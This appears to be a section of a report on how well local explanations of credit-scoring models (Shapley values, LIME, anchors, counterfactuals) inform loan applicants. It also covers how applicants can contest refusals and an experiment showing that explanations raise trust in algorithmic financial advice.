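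A similar limit on how fast the risk can change gives a counterfactual a safety margin. Suppose the lender approves applicants with a risk of up to 10%, the counterfactual has a risk of 7%, and the risk cannot change by more than 2 points per €1,000 of income. The lender would then also approve anyone whose income was up to €1,500 lower, if everything else matched. This margin matters because few applicants will reapply with exactly the values in the letter.

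An applicant's Shapley values use only the average prediction and predictions for cases that share at least one value with the applicant. Some of those cases are far from the applicant, but a deep enough tree can still give any finite group of other people any predictions, using tiny branches that avoid those cases. The applicant's Shapley values therefore don't show what the model predicts for other people. This is true even for generalised additive models, where interventional Shapley values recover each variable's contribution exactly. If a variable's curve can jump anywhere, its height at a debt ratio of 40% gives no information about its height at 41%.

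Shapley values can also be uninformative when variables are correlated. Günther and colleagues studied models that are constant within each cell of a grid. They found that Shapley values were informative when the data could fall anywhere on the grid, but not when two variables were always equal and the average prediction was fixed. In the latter case, the Shapley values depend on combinations of inputs that never occur, as with the second credit report in the earlier example.

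### Certainty and probability

These results concern what a recipient can conclude with certainty, which is a demanding standard. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 0.95. For any ten other people who meet its conditions, the recipient cannot rule out that the model treats all ten differently from the applicant. But if the ten are a random sample of those who meet the conditions, the chance of this is about one in ten trillion. An anchor can therefore be uninformative in the paper's sense and still support a good guess about how the model treats others who meet its conditions.

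The researchers also proved that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as their conditions do not overlap). Even 10,000 Shapley explanations do not by themselves rule out any pattern of predictions for new applicants. A lender can still use a random sample of 10,000 to estimate the average importance of a variable. The researchers leave to future work conclusions that are only highly probable.

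The positive results can also make an explanation seem more useful than it is, because the definition establishes only whether an explanation contains any information, not how much. Real models have finite complexity. For example, an ensemble of 400 trees, each six levels deep, is equivalent to a single tree with at most 2,400 levels, so Shapley values become informative for someone who knows that limit. But the proof relies on a sample of about 2²⁴⁰⁰ applicants, so this information has no practical value.

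For lenders, the main consequence is that generalising from a local explanation also requires global knowledge of the model, such as a tree's maximum depth or a limit on how fast the model's output can change. A letter that contains only the local result leaves the recipient to assume that the model behaves smoothly nearby.

### Contesting a refusal

An applicant may accept a refusal and ask what to change, or may believe it was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) study the second case in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They call a decision epistemically correct if it follows from the applicant's true data, the true probability of repayment given those data, and the lender's own threshold. An applicant who can show that a refusal was incorrect in this sense has a strong case for reversing it.

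Even combined with sound intuitions about lending, common explanations prove only that the lender has made a wrong decision about the applicant or someone similar. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the lender refuses an applicant with a debt ratio of 40.1% but would approve one with 40.0%. If two such similar people should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Sharp differences can also be justified, as when one applicant is 17 and the other is 18.

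LIME provides even weaker evidence. If it shows predicted risk rising with income when true risk falls, and its fit is close enough, some nearby predictions must be wrong, but the errors may be too small to change any decision. An anchor can conflict with a reason that the applicant considers sufficient for approval. If the anchor's precision is 95% and more than 5% of nearby cases meet both the anchor's conditions and the applicant's, the lender must be refusing some people it should approve, though not necessarily this applicant.

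Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same process, and 60 would refuse an applicant while 40 would approve. Only one decision is correct, so at least 40 of the models are wrong about this person. The disagreement is a good reason to review the refusal, but it does not show which group is wrong.

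An applicant can also look for incorrect data. If the refused applicant's debt ratio and missed payment were both recorded wrongly, correcting the debt ratio alone would reverse the decision, but correcting only the missed payment would not. Shapley values based on all applicants would have led this person to check the missed payment first.

The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Such a fact may overturn the model's result even if the model processed its inputs correctly. The lender may have no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to argue that it changes the risk enough to justify a different decision.

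Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting applicants submit a limited number of altered applications to the model to help them find data errors that matter. This model-agnostic access goes further than the explanation the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested, because applicants would choose which data to vary. The researchers argue that the GDPR may already support such access, but acknowledge that it could expose proprietary information and that training many comparable models would add to a lender's costs.

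Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a similar right to test decisions with modified inputs, based on a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithms. Among resolved cases, people succeeded in 101 of 109 when they had some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of 11 when they had none. As Stewart acknowledges, this is weak support for the proposal, because people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain access. One person coded all the cases and counted borderline ones as having access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims. That rule could itself have linked access with success.

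### Explanations and trust in financial advice

People may also trust an explanation that contains no real information about the model. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* tested how different explanations affected people's willingness to follow advice. In the study, 449 online workers in the United States ran a virtual lemonade stand for 14 days, with profits worth real money. Each day they saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, then chose how many cups to make.

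From the third day, an adviser recommended a number of cups. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions:

- A human expert gave the recommendation.
- An algorithm gave it without an explanation.
- A "global" explanation added that the algorithm used data from lemonade stands over several years.
- A "feature-based" explanation, intended to resemble a local one, also mentioned the participant's previous sales and market demand.
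- A "performance-based" explanation added to the global text that the algorithm was 90% certain.

On the first day of advice, 73% of participants with the performance-based explanation followed the advice, compared with an average of 57% for the other explanation types. The global explanation made no significant difference compared with no explanation. After several days of perfect advice, the researchers made the algorithm fail badly by recommending ten cups on a day with no demand. The share of participants who followed the advice the next day fell by 41% among those without an explanation, 21% among those with the performance-based one and 16% among those with the feature-based one. Participants were also willing to pay more for the algorithm's advice if it came with any explanation, an average of 3.5 cents instead of 2.

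The experiment did not compare global and local explanations, because the feature-based text named the same kinds of data every day and never stated how any of them had affected that day's recommendation. The texts also did not describe how the adviser worked. On the days of perfect advice, the researchers set the recommendation to the demand that would occur. Participants therefore appear to have kept more faith in the adviser after its failure because of a sentence describing a process that did not exist. The evidence for this is modest, since both differences from the group without an explanation were only just statistically significant, and the study made many comparisons.

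The stakes were also far lower than in a loan application, and participants chose whether to take advice rather than receiving a decision about themselves. Still, the result is a reason not to judge explanations by how much people trust them, since a lender could increase applicants' trust with a longer letter that gives them no better grounds for it.

### Simpler models, added information and narrower uses

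One response is to use a simpler model, so that the recipient can know its limits. A tree three levels deep has at most eight final groups, which a lender could print on one page. The FSI cites research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. A lender with such a model could meet the European duties by giving the applicant the whole rule and marking the part that applied. How much worse the simpler model predicts varies between datasets.

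A lender that keeps a complex model can also state how far each explanation holds. With an ensemble of trees, the lender can find the nearest split values on either side of each of the applicant's values and report, for example, that the decision would be the same for any debt ratio from 41% to 43% and any monthly income from €1,800 to €1,850. These ranges form an anchor with a precision of exactly 1, so they are always informative.

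Someone who can only query the model may test thousands of cases in that region and find no change, but cannot prove that there is none between them. They also cannot prove that a counterfactual is the closest one when the variables are continuous, unless they know some limit on the model's complexity. For a single decision tree, a lender with access to the model can prove this by measuring the distance from the applicant to every final group with the opposite decision. A model-specific method can therefore support a stronger claim even if it returns the same counterfactual.

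The guaranteed region may be too small to help much. If an ensemble's trees split debt ratios at 600 evenly spaced values between 0% and 100%, the output is guaranteed to stay the same only within a range of about a sixth of a percentage point. The decision will often stay the same over a wider range, but proving this takes more computation. Developers can also limit complexity during training, for example by capping the depth of trees or the rate at which a neural network's output can change.

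Local explanations need less supporting evidence when someone can check them another way. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations are useful for exploring data and finding faults in code. If an explanation suggests that a model relies on a suspicious variable, a developer can look at the training data, change the variable for other applicants or retrain the model without it. A misleading explanation then wastes some of the developer's time. An applicant usually cannot make these checks, and may spend months on a change that does not affect the next decision.
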